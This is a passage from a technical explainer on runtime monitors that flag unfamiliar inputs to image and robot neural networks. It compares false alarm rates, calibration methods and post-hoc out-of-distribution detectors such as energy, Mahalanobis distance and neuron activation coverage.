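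The assumption that bits differ independently fits the measurements less well. In this simple model, the digit monitor's 7.66% alarm rate at radius 0 implies that each of its 40 bits differs with probability 0.2%. The alarm rate should then be 0.3% at radius 1 and 0.007% at radius 2, but Cheng and colleagues measured 2.01% and 0.6%. So an unfamiliar digit pattern often differs in several bits at once, either because neurons switch together or because a few images are unusual in many ways.

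The false alarm rate at a given radius depends on whether neurons switch together. Suppose the 400 neurons form 40 groups of ten, and all ten neurons in a group always agree. Radius 2 then flags 55% of familiar inputs instead of 99%, because an input often changes no group. Radius 13 flags 19% instead of 3%, because it allows a change in one group but not in two. A team that chose radius 13 by assuming that neurons switch independently would get about six times as many false alarms as it expected.

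A real record also holds thousands of patterns, and an input needs to be close to only one of them. He et al. found that inputs of the same class tend to have patterns a small Hamming distance apart. On MNIST, they classified images using only the labels of the nearest whole-network patterns, with 98.6% to 99.5% accuracy across five convolutional networks. A new image's exact pattern is almost certainly missing from the record of such a network, but the closest recorded patterns usually belong to the right digit. Allowing matches within a Hamming radius could therefore plausibly work even for very long patterns, as long as the radius grows with pattern length.

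### Boxes with more sides

A box monitor that has recorded n values for a neuron raises a false alarm when a new familiar input produces a value outside their range. If ties are impossible and all the inputs come independently from the same source, the new value is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It falls outside the range only if it ranks highest or lowest, so the probability of a false alarm from that neuron is 2/(n + 1), regardless of how its values are distributed.

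A box over d neurons flags an input if any of its d values is out of range. The rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 2d/(n + 1). This limit holds however the neurons depend on each other. If they are independent, the exact rate is 1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d:

| Inputs in the class record | 40 neurons | 400 neurons | 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 98% | nearly 100% |
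| 1,000 | 7.7% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 12% | 74% |
| 60,000 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |

With ten times as many neurons, a monitor needs ten times as much data to keep the same false alarm rate. At the opposite extreme, if all 4,096 neurons always rise and fall together, they act as a single neuron, and the rate with 6,000 inputs is 2/6,001, or 0.03%. The rate for real layers lies between 0.03% and 74%, but the formula doesn't determine where.

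ReLU outputs cause fewer false alarms because they can't be negative. If a neuron was off for at least one recorded input, its lower limit is zero and only the upper limit can cause an alarm. This halves each neuron's chance of a false alarm to 1/(n + 1), and the rate for 4,096 independent neurons drops from 74% to 49%. A neuron that is rarely on has almost the same chance of causing a false alarm as one that is often on, provided that it came on for at least one recorded input, because in both cases the new value has to be the highest of all n + 1 values.

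Splitting a class into clusters removes empty space from a large box but raises the false alarm rate. Suppose a team divides 6,000 inputs into ten clusters of 600 and draws a box around each. If a new input can fit only the box of its own cluster, the relevant n is 600, and the rate for 40 independent neurons rises from 1.3% to about 12%.

### Several layers and many tokens

Checking more than one layer gives a familiar input more chances to trigger a false alarm. For boxes, adding a layer increases d by the number of neurons in that layer. In general, if each of k independent checks has a false alarm rate of r, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − r)^k. Four layers with a rate of 1% each give a combined rate of 3.9%, which may be tolerable.

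The number of tokens in a text is a bigger problem. If tokens were independent, a monitor that flags 0.1% of familiar tokens would flag 63% of familiar 1,000-token texts. To flag only 1% of those texts, it could flag at most about one familiar token in 100,000.

Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, which reduces the number of texts with false alarms. If false alarms came in runs of ten tokens, a rate of 0.1% per token would affect only about 10% of the texts. If all the tokens in a text always passed or failed together, it would affect 0.1%. The rate per token is therefore a poor predictor of the rate per text, so a team needs to measure the rate on whole texts.

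A box monitor can avoid the problem of dependence between tokens by treating each text as a single input and recording the highest and lowest value that each neuron reaches anywhere in it. The counting argument then applies to texts, and the false alarm rate is at most 2d/(n + 1) for n recorded texts. This bound requires new texts to come from the same source as the recorded ones, with the same mixture of lengths. To guarantee a rate below 1%, a team would need about 820,000 texts for a layer of 4,096 neurons, or about 26 million for 32 such layers.

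That's a lot of text, but language models train on far more, and the finished record would contain only 262,144 numbers. It might not catch anything, though, because its boxes would stretch to the most extreme values in 26 million texts.

### Training inputs are not fresh inputs

Good–Turing and the ranking argument both rely on symmetry between the recorded inputs and the new one. Training breaks this symmetry because it adjusts the weights to suit the recorded inputs without using the new one.

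Cheng and colleagues' traffic-sign network misclassified 0.02% of its training images but about 3% of its validation images, so it responded differently to the two sets. The gap was smaller for their digit network, at 0.66% and 1.19%. When a network fits its training images as closely as the traffic-sign network did, their activations may well be more regular than those of new images. The actual false alarm rate would then be higher than the formulas predict.

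Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, looked at how training changes the regions around individual images. They trained small networks to tell the digits 0 and 4 apart in pictures shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. As training progressed, region boundaries tended to move away from both training and test images, leaving more images with no boundary close by. But the task was very easy, and the method computes upper limits on the number of regions near an image, so it could miss a moderate difference between training and test images.

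A team can restore the symmetry by building the record from images it kept out of training. The ranking argument then holds exactly, though the record will usually be much smaller.

Repeated data cause a different error. Two consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical and often produce the same pattern. Few patterns then occur only once, so Good–Turing gives a low estimate even if the record covers just a handful of streets. In the formula for boxes, 6,000 frames from ten drives may count for little more than ten independent inputs. Removing one drive at a time from the record and checking its frames against the rest would give a more realistic estimate.

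### Data per class

The number of monitored neurons alone can't explain the 2018 results. At radius 0, the stop sign monitor flagged 33% of the images, more than four times the rate of the digit monitor, although it covered only 21 neurons and the digit monitor covered 40.

The amount of data is a likely reason, since each digit has about 6,000 training images, while the traffic-sign classes that Henzinger and colleagues used had fewer than 1,000. Cheng and colleagues don't give the number of stop signs in their training set. Photographs of signs also vary more than scanned digits, and the traffic-sign network had overfitted more, which could also explain part of the difference. Still, the formulas give a higher false alarm rate when there is less data. For boxes over 84 independent neurons, the width of the traffic-sign network's last hidden layer, the rate would be 2.8% with 6,000 images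 per class and 15% with 1,000.

The monitor keeps a separate record for each class, so it can flag a third of the familiar inputs in a rare class even when its overall false alarm rate is 1%, as in the top row of the box table. Rare classes, such as emergency vehicles or unusual road signs, are often the most important.

If the network stays the same, adding more familiar inputs can lower the false alarm rate but can't raise it, because each input can only add patterns to the record or widen its boxes. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes the Good–Toulmin estimator, which predicts how many new patterns a given number of additional inputs would reveal. A team can use this prediction to decide whether collecting those inputs is worthwhile.

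Retraining the network on the larger dataset is riskier. When He and colleagues trained networks on larger samples, the redundancy ratio fell toward zero on both the training and test images. A larger sample should produce more repeated patterns if the regions stay the same, but the retrained networks divided the input space more finely, which more than offset this. A bigger training set could therefore increase false alarms for an exact-match monitor that reads the whole network. They tested only small fully connected networks, with patterns taken from all the hidden layers, so the result may not apply to a monitor that reads a late layer of a large network.

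### What has to grow with the network

The table shows what would keep the false alarm rate steady when the number of monitored neurons rises from 40 to 400. The middle column assumes independent neurons, with the same 2% chance of a changed bit as before. The last column assumes the new neurons are exact copies of the old ones, with nine copies of each.

| Record | If the neurons are independent | If the new neurons are copies |
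|---|---|---|
| Exact patterns | vastly more data | no change |
| Patterns with a radius | radius from 2 to 13 | radius from 2 to 20 |
| Boxes | ten times as much data per class | no change |

Exact matching scales badly because the number of likely patterns grows combinatorially with the number of neurons. There are 40 ways to change one bit in 40, but about 15 quadrillion ways to change eight bits in 400. No feasible amount of data could fill a record of that size, so an exact-match monitor can work on a wide layer only if most of its neurons are redundant. Late layers of a well-trained classifier may come close to this, but the network as a whole clearly doesn't.

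Boxes have the most dependable guarantee, because the limit of 2d/(n + 1) holds however the neurons are related. It requires only that the recorded and new inputs be interchangeable, which is easier to arrange than independent neurons. A radius has no comparable formula. The right value depends on how the neurons switch together, so a team can find it only by testing on new inputs similar to the training data.

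## Ways to lower the false alarm rate, and what they cost

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour, so a monitor that flags 1% of familiar images would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Cheng considers such a rate unacceptable for automated driving. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would require a rate below 0.003%. Enlarging the Hamming radius lowers the rate but treats all neurons alike. The other remedies use more information about the network, the data or the order in which alarms arrive.

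### Allowing for small changes to the training inputs

The paper that introduced the two-bit code also describes Cheng's "robust" monitor. For each training input, this monitor records the lowest and highest values that each monitored neuron could take if every number in the input changed by up to Δ. A box monitor then stretches its box to contain all these ranges. An on-off monitor records 1 if a neuron's whole range is above the threshold, 0 if none of it is, and "don't care" if the range includes values on both sides. A "don't care" matches either bit.

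In the three-neuron network from the first section, the training input x = 1.05 gives the pattern 101, but neuron c is only just on. With Δ = 0.1, x could be anything from 0.95 to 1.15, and c would be off for part of that range. The robust record is therefore 10–, which accepts both 101 and 100. A later input of 0.98 gives 100 and passes. A Hamming radius of 1 would also accept 100, along with 001 and 111, which no small change to the training input can produce.

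A "don't care" bit takes almost no memory, because the decision diagram skips it. But each one doubles the number of patterns that a training input adds to the record. With 20 "don't care" bits out of 40, a single image adds about a million patterns.

In return, the monitor guarantees that when it raises an alarm, every training input differs from the new input by more than Δ in at least one coordinate. For images, this prevents alarms caused by sensor noise and slight changes in lighting, which were behind many of the false alarms that prompted the design. It helps much less with other ordinary differences between familiar images, because moving a car sideways by a few pixels can change many pixel values by far more than Δ.

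The guarantee also prevents the monitor from catching some attacks. An attacker can sometimes make a network fail by changing every pixel very slightly. If the changes to a training image stay within Δ, a robust monitor with a single record for all classes will always accept the altered image.

### Bounds that loosen with depth

Computing the exact range of a neuron deep in a network is hard, so Cheng's implementation works through the network one layer at a time and keeps only an interval for each neuron. This is fast, but it ignores how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 in the small network. Neurons a and b can each reach 1, but they are never both positive, so c = max(0, a + 2b − 1) can't exceed 1. The interval method gives c an upper bound of 2 because it allows a and b to be 1 at once.

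Such errors build up from layer to layer. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) calculated this growth in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* for layers that only rotate or reflect their input. Each layer multiplies the width of the intervals by about √(2n/π), where n is the number of neurons, which is about 5 for 40 neurons. After four such layers, the intervals are about 650 times their original width, although the tightest possible box would be only about 5 times that width.

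The problem persists in trained networks, even though they are not random rotations. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the ratio of the tightest box's width to the width that the interval method gives. They proved that in linear networks, before training, this ratio falls exponentially with depth, and their experiments with ReLU networks agreed. Training a network specifically to keep its intervals tight brought the ratio close to 1 but reduced accuracy. Other kinds of training barely raised the ratio.

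Loose bounds preserve the guarantee, since a range that is too wide still contains the true one, but they make the monitor accept more than it needs to and so miss detections. One solution, which Cheng's design allows, is to start the small changes at a later layer. If they start at the layer just before the monitored one, the interval for each neuron is exact, but the guarantee then applies to inputs with similar values in that layer rather than to similar images. Another solution, which Krukowski and colleagues recommend, is affine arithmetic. It tracks which quantities depend on the same input, so it is exact for linear layers and approximates only at the ReLUs, though the amount of computation varies with the input.

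### The race-track trial

Cheng tested the robust monitor on a laboratory race track, with a network that turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle to follow. The best ordinary monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.62%, and the robust version lowered this to 0.125%. At ten frames a second, that is a drop from about one false alarm every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds.

The test also included darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, all missing from the training data. The paper reports that detection of these stayed "roughly the same" but gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how much detection, if any, was lost in removing those 178 alarms an hour. The figure of 0.125% isn't enough to judge the robust monitor, because some monitors in the trial had no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm at all.

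### Tolerating a few neurons out of range

A box monitor raises an alarm if even one neuron leaves its range. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (2021), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues proposed raising an alarm only when several do. For each class, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every neuron's activation and treat values between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ as normal. The monitor raises an alarm if too few neurons have normal values.

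If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, about 5% of familiar inputs fall outside its interval. With 40 independent neurons, the number of tolerated violations makes an enormous difference:

| Neurons allowed out of range | Familiar inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.3% |

Neuron activations often don't follow a bell curve, particularly after a ReLU has set the negative values to zero. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution and says that at most 1/k² of the values lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. That limit is 25% for k = 2. Lowering it to 5% takes k = 4.5, which makes the intervals more than twice as wide as at k = 2.

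Hashemi and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the number of votes from data. To compare their monitor with the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, they set the voting threshold so that both had similar false alarm rates. Their monitor then detected unknown classes about as well as the boxes or better, and clearly better on the CIFAR-10 photographs. But both methods sometimes had high false alarm rates and low detection rates, which Hashemi and colleagues describe as a problem for industrial use.

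On handwritten digits, monitoring only the last hidden layer detected 73.5% of the unknown digits, with a false alarm rate of 6.4%. Monitoring the last three layers raised these figures to 79.5% and 7.5%. Adding a fourth, earlier layer raised detection by only half a percentage point and false alarms by 2.3 points. The paper defines its false alarm rate as a share of the flagged inputs but also calls it the type-1 error, which is a share of the familiar inputs, so these rates may not be comparable with those from other studies. A follow-up, *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (2024), combines the intervals with boxes.

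Voting misses inputs that strongly affect only a few neurons. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, measured this effect with a hardware monitor that reads eight summary features, such as the average brightness of the image, the largest activation in one layer and the network's confidence. Severely reduced contrast mainly changes one of the eight, the spread of the pixel values. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, a check on that feature alone caught 82.4% of the low-contrast images, while a summed Hamming distance, which pools the deviations of all the features, caught 0.1%. They therefore went back to flagging any input with even one feature out of range, and they control false alarms by adjusting the width of the ranges.

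### Setting the threshold on held-out inputs

If a monitor produces a score, such as the number of neurons out of range or the distance to the nearest recorded pattern, a team can choose the false alarm rate in advance. To do this, the team needs some familiar inputs that were not used to train the network or build the record.

Suppose nine such inputs have scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the team sets the threshold at 4. A new familiar input triggers a false alarm only if it scores higher than all nine. As with the boxes, each of the ten inputs is equally likely to rank highest, so the chance of this is at most one in ten. With a threshold of 2, the chance is at most two in ten. In general, for a target rate α and m held-out inputs, the threshold is the score in position

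⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is a conformal threshold. It makes no assumption about the network, the number of neurons or how they are related.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out inputs. With only nine held-out inputs, there is a 13% chance that the actual false alarm rate is above 20%, so a team should use hundreds or thousands. The team should also set a separate threshold for each class, to keep false alarms from concentrating in rare classes.

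Calibration can therefore fix the false alarm rate for a network of any size, but it doesn't make a poor score better. Take the earlier illustration in which each bit of a familiar input differs from the record with probability 2%. Suppose an unfamiliar input always flips six particular bits, and the rest vary as usual. The radius in each row is the smallest that keeps false alarms under 5%:

| Neurons | Radius | Unfamiliar inputs flagged |
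|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 100% |
| 400 | 13 | 53% |
| 4,096 | 97 | 14% |

The six changed bits are easy to detect among 40 neurons but not among 4,096, so adding neurons to a calibrated monitor leads to missed detections instead of the extra false alarms an uncalibrated monitor would raise. This happens because the added neurons don't respond to whatever is unusual about the input. If they did, more neurons would help. For example, if an input flipped each bit with probability 15%, the monitor would catch it 95% of the time with 40 neurons and almost always with 400.

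Lowering the false alarm rate can greatly reduce detection in practice too. Sateesan and Dushku trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The entropy of the network's output, a measure of how uncertain its prediction is, separated the two datasets fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.836. But a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms caught only 2.8% of the house numbers, because some ordinary CIFAR-10 images produce equally high entropy.

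The ranking argument also holds only if new familiar inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. If the light fades a little and each bit differs with probability 4% instead of 2%, the false alarm rate rises from about 5% to 21% for 40 neurons, and from about 3% to 73% for 400. The wide layer's radius is proportionally closer to the usual number of differing bits, so a modest drift pushes most inputs past it.

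### Thresholds that move after deployment

One response to drift is to keep adjusting the threshold. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, do this for robots whose controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their monitor doesn't look for unseen patterns. It is a small network trained to predict from the controller's activations whether the robot will fail at its task. But the rule for moving the threshold τ works with any score between 0 and 1:

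τ ← τ + η(A − α)

Here α is the target rate, η is the step size, and A is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm during the run and 0 otherwise. The threshold starts at a conformal value and changes only after runs in which the robot succeeded, since only those can contain a false alarm. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold stays steady on average when one success in ten triggers an alarm. After N successes, the overall false alarm rate is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes, however conditions have changed.

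In simulation, the false alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9% across the test suites. It rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the colours of the objects changed together. The robot failed so often under those conditions that there were few successes to learn from. The guarantee allows this because it covers the robot's whole history, so a period with few false alarms can offset one with many.

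The guarantee also doesn't cover detection. When Jadhav and colleagues let the threshold move after every run, including failures, the rule treated correct alarms as excess and kept raising the threshold. False alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of the failing runs, compared with 94% when the threshold moved only after successful runs.

Moving a threshold also can't fix a score that no longer ranks failures above successes. On recordings of real robots, the original monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.54 when the robot switched to another task or a new version of its controller. Refitting the monitor's last layer after each run raised it to 0.66. Before the switch, however, the refitted monitor did worse than the original, scoring 0.56 against 0.62. The recordings give no false alarm rate for real robots because only five runs were available for calibration, and with five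 runs the strictest conformal threshold still allows a rate of one in six.

All of this depends on finding out how each run ended. Operators can usually tell within a minute whether a robot has picked up a cup, but they may never learn whether a network labeled a road scene correctly.

### Pooling alarms over time

A monitor doesn't have to catch unfamiliar conditions on the first image if they last. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor flagged 13.6% of the house-number images at a false alarm rate of 1.03%. Because it missed about six in seven, they don't claim that it reliably detects single unfamiliar images, only that such a monitor can help detect a sustained shift.

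Their prototype raises an alarm when it has flagged at least two of the last three images. If it flags each image independently with probability p, the chance for any three images is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For familiar images this is 0.03%, and for house numbers it is 5%. They also consider a stricter rule of four out of six. The table shows how long each rule would take on average to raise an alarm, calculated from the two rates and assuming independent flags:

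| Rule | Only familiar images | Only house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| any flagged image | 97 images | 7 images |
| 2 of the last 3 | 4,800 images | 36 images |
| 4 of the last 6 | 9.2 million images | roughly 500 images |

At ten frames a second, the strictest rule would give a false alarm about every 11 days instead of every 10 seconds. It would take about 50 seconds to flag a stream of house numbers, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel 1.4 km. It would never flag an isolated strange image.

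The wait for an alarm depends heavily on how often the monitor flags individual images. It flagged 76% of images with severely reduced contrast and 15% of those with heavy fog, but for most kinds of blur, noise and compression it flagged less than 2.3%. At 2.3%, the four-of-six rule would take more than ten hours to raise an alarm.

These calculations are probably too optimistic about false alarms. Sateesan and Dushku tested separate photographs, and acknowledge that a team would have to check the rule on familiar images in their real order. An ordinary but slightly unusual lorry in view for one second could cause ten flags in a row and set off a false alarm under either rule. A longer window, or one that uses only one frame every few seconds, would help but delay detection further.

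Pooling works best for faults that persist until fixed. Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the network's stored weights. The monitor flagged 66.5% to 100% of images after flips that badly damaged accuracy, and stayed near its normal false alarm rate after harmless ones. Even at the 66.5% rate, the two-of-three rule would raise an alarm within twelve images at least 99% of the time, again assuming independent flags.

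### Asking a person

A team can also have someone review the flagged inputs and correct the monitor when it was wrong. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) describes a monitor that can be corrected this way while the network is in use. For each neuron, the monitor divides the input's distance from the centre of a cluster of training examples by half the width of the box around that cluster. The largest of these ratios is the score, so an input with a score of 1 is on the edge of the box.

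The threshold for each class starts at 1, and a person supplies the correct label for every flagged image. If the network was right and fewer than 90% of recent alarms have been justified, the monitor shifts its cluster centres and raises the threshold partway to the wrongly flagged image's score. If the image belongs to a new class, the system saves it and retrains a copy of the network once there are enough examples.

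Lukina and colleagues started with networks that knew about half of the classes in each dataset. They report precision, the share of alarms that were justified:

| Dataset | Adaptive monitor | Fixed boxes | Softmax below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Clothing | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Letters and digits | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

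Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so unlike the false alarm rate, it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In this test, about half of the images were initially from unknown classes. A monitor that catches 80% of unfamiliar images and flags 1% of familiar ones would have 99% precision at that proportion. If only one image in a thousand were unfamiliar, the same monitor's precision would be 7%. The paper leaves the case of rare unfamiliar inputs to future work.

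With fewer alarms, the adaptive monitor's system also discovered fewer new classes. On the set of letters and digits, it learned at most 42 of the 47 classes, while the systems using fixed boxes or the softmax check learned all 47. A person sees only the images that the monitor flags, so nobody corrects it for the ones it misses, and its thresholds can only rise between retrainings.

Labeling also takes a lot of human work. The digit experiment allowed up to 3,000 questions for 60,000 images, or one for every twenty images. On the race track, false alarms alone would have required someone to answer a question every 16 seconds with the ordinary monitor and every 80 seconds with the robust one.

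## Detectors that score distance or density, and how they compare

The adaptive monitor of Lukina and colleagues measures how far an input lies from the centre of a box, and most machine-learning research on unfamiliar inputs uses a similar numerical score. A detector gives stranger inputs higher scores and flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold τ. The detectors below are all "post-hoc", meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. Some score the network's output, while others score the input's position among the training features or the behaviour of single neurons.

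### Scores from the network's output

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_i = e^(f_i) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The oldest of these detectors flags an input if the largest p_i is too small. Earlier sections compared this confidence check with boxes.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the logits (10, 6, 5) and another (5, 1, 0). Both get a top probability of 0.976, although the second image produced much weaker evidence for every class. The energy score keeps that information:

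E = −log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The first image has an energy of −10.02 and the second −5.02. Wan and colleagues explain that unfamiliar images tend to have lower logits and therefore higher energy, so the detector flags high energies. −E always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, where K is the number of classes and log K is 2.3 for ten classes. Checking the energy is therefore much like checking the largest logit alone.

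Dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 3, the top probability in the example falls from 0.976 to 0.69. Cheng and colleagues tried this on the digit classifier that had been confident about pictures of clothes. With T = 3 and a cutoff of 0.6, it rejected many of those pictures and still performed well on digits.

### Distance from the training features

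Mahalanobis distance uses the activation vector z of a late layer, usually the last one before the output. For each class c, the engineers compute the average training vector μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class average:

S(z) = min over c of √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

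Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both two standard deviations from the average on each neuron, so a box that reaches that far accepts both. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, and the second is larger because one neuron went up while the other went down.

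The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve, with the same shape for every class. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that real features may not fit this assumption. A 2025 variant, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to length 1. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses it as a current reference method.

The k-nearest-neighbour score stores the training vectors and measures the distance from z to the k-th closest one, without assuming that the vectors follow a bell curve. The five vectors from the section on boxes lie in two clusters, with (0.9, 0.9) in the empty space between them. With k = 2, (0.9, 0.9) scores 0.71, while (0.15, 0.7), inside one of the clusters, scores 0.21. Using k = 2 instead of k = 1 also prevents a single odd training example from making the points around it look familiar.

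The drawback of storing every training vector is the space it takes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the last feature layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons. Storing one box per class takes 4.1 million numbers. Mahalanobis distance takes about the same, half for the averages and half for the covariance matrix. Storing every training vector takes 2.5 billion, about 600 times as many, though a team can store just a sample instead.

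### Neuron activation coverage

Liu and colleagues borrow from software testing the idea that mistakes are more likely in states that the training data rarely reached. Their method, neuron activation coverage, estimates how common each neuron's current state was in training and averages these estimates across neurons.

**The state of a neuron** combines its output with its influence on the decision. Let p be the network's softmax output and u the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(u‖p) measures how far p is from u. The state of neuron i, with output z_i, is

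ẑ_i = σ(z_i · ∂D/∂z_i), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−αx)).

The function σ maps the product to the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the steepness. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the derivative is the sum over all classes of the neuron's weight for the class times (p_c − 1/K).

If a network with two classes outputs p = (0.9, 0.1), the differences from uniform are 0.4 and −0.4. A neuron with an output of 2 and weights of 1 and −0.5 then has the product 2 × (1 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.4)) = 1.2, and with α = 1 its state is 0.77. With a less confident output of p = (0.55, 0.45), the same neuron's state is 0.54. A neuron with equal weights for both classes can't change which class scores higher, so its state is always 0.5, however active it is. The gradient ranking in the 2018 monitor doesn't discount such neurons.

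**The coverage function** says how well the training data cover a state:

Φ(ẑ) = min(κ(ẑ), r) / r

Here κ is the probability density of the neuron's state over the training data, and r is the density that counts as full coverage. In practice, Liu and colleagues divide the range of states into M bins and count the training inputs in each. Coverage is the count divided by a required number O*, capped at 1. For the last block of their CIFAR-10 network, they use 1,000 training images, 50 bins and O* = 50. A state whose bin holds 80 images has a coverage of 1, one whose bin holds 10 has 0.2, and one whose bin is empty has 0.

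The detector averages coverage over the neurons in each layer, then adds up the layer averages to get a score. It flags an input if the score is too low.

A histogram can show a gap in the middle of a neuron's range, which a single box can't. The coverage score also tolerates small samples because it averages over neurons. For a single box drawn around 1,000 images in a layer of 2,048 independent neurons, the ranking formula from the section on false alarms gives a false-alarm rate of 98%. The coverage score changes little when a few neurons leave their usual states, but for the same reason it can miss an input that strongly affects only a few.

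Like the older kinds of neuron coverage, the method treats each neuron separately and does not record which states occurred together. The derivative adds some joint information because it makes each neuron's state depend on the network's whole prediction.

### Coverage against 21 earlier methods

Liu and colleagues compared coverage with 21 post-hoc detectors. Besides AUROC, they report a figure called FPR95. In their usage, it is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so it gives the misses at a 5% false alarm rate. (Under the opposite convention, where unfamiliar inputs are the "positives", the same name stands for the false alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%.)

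For a network trained on CIFAR-10, coverage missed an average of 18.3% of the inputs from four test sets (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes), while nearest neighbours, the best earlier method, missed 24.3%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, coverage missed 40.1% and the best earlier method missed 50.7%.

On ImageNet, coverage has the highest AUROC for each test set when averaged over two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The separate results look different:

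| Network | Test images | Coverage | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.965 | 0.971 (ASH) |
| ResNet-50 | OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 0.915 | 0.933 (ASH) |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 0.979 | 0.980 (ViM) |
| Transformer | iNaturalist | 0.937 | 0.961 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| Transformer | OpenImage-O | 0.916 | 0.924 (Mahalanobis) |
| Transformer | Textures | 0.942 | 0.927 (SHE) |

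Coverage scores best in one comparison in six, but it has the highest average because the other detectors are less consistent. ASH, which prunes activations before the output layer, scores best on two of the ResNet-50 tests but between 0.49 and 0.56 on the transformer, which is close to chance. Consistency may matter more than a 0.01 lead for a team that can't test every detector on its own network.

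Coverage also performs poorly with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and photographs of scenes from Places365 as the unfamiliar data. Its AUROC is 0.731, lower than that of 15 of the 21 earlier methods. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network's modest accuracy of 77% makes its neurons less stable.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on the last block of ResNet-50 with ImageNet, leaving out one or more of its three ingredients: the neuron's output, its weight in the decision, and the network's confidence. With the output alone, the detector missed 45.7% of the unfamiliar images. Adding either of the other two reduced this only slightly, to 43.4% and 44.7%, but using all three reduced it to 26.9%. So on this test, a monitor that records only activation values leaves out a lot of useful information.

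The method needs careful tuning. Each of the four layers has its own α, M and O*, so there are twelve values to set. In a test on one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, raising α from 100 to 1,000 increased the miss rate from 23.5% to 92.7%. Liu and colleagues choose the settings using out-of-distribution validation images, as Olber and colleagues do for their patterns. For ImageNet, those images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the three test sets.

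Building the record takes about 5 seconds for one layer of ResNet-50, compared with 18 minutes for ViM, which combines features with logits. Running the detector requires a backward pass to compute the derivatives, but with one layer the total time was about the same as for the other detectors. With three layers, the total time rose by three quarters.

Liu and colleagues also used coverage to judge whole networks. They measured how much of each neuron's range the training data covered, and used this to predict which snapshot saved during training would do best on a new style of image, such as sketches after training on photographs, cartoons and art. For four networks, the average rank correlation with accuracy on the new style was between 0.41 and 0.66 for coverage, and between 0.30 and 0.62 for ordinary validation accuracy. The snapshots chosen by coverage were only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage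 points more accurate than those chosen by validation accuracy, so coverage is a slightly better guide but still a rough one.

### The neural activation prior

Wan and colleagues build a score from the few very strong responses that familiar images tend to produce just before pooling. For each of the C channels, they divide the largest activation by the mean, then square the ratio and average:

S = (1/C) · Σ_j (Max_j / (Mean_j + ε))²

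The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A channel with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 contributes 16, while one with four 1s contributes 1, although both have a mean of 1. Low scores suggest an unfamiliar input.

This method uses no record of the training data. Wan and colleagues intend it as a supplement to other scores and combine it with energy as (−E)^w · S^(1−w). They choose the weight w by testing on blurred and noisy copies of the training images, so a team doesn't need to collect unfamiliar ones. Such combinations reduced the share of unfamiliar images missed at a 5% false alarm rate from 15.1% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10, from 41.4% to 25.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 35.7% to 29.9% on ImageNet.

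For transformers, they use the largest attention weight of the token that collects information for the final classification. The mean is unnecessary because attention weights add up to 1.

### What a stored set offers, and what a score offers

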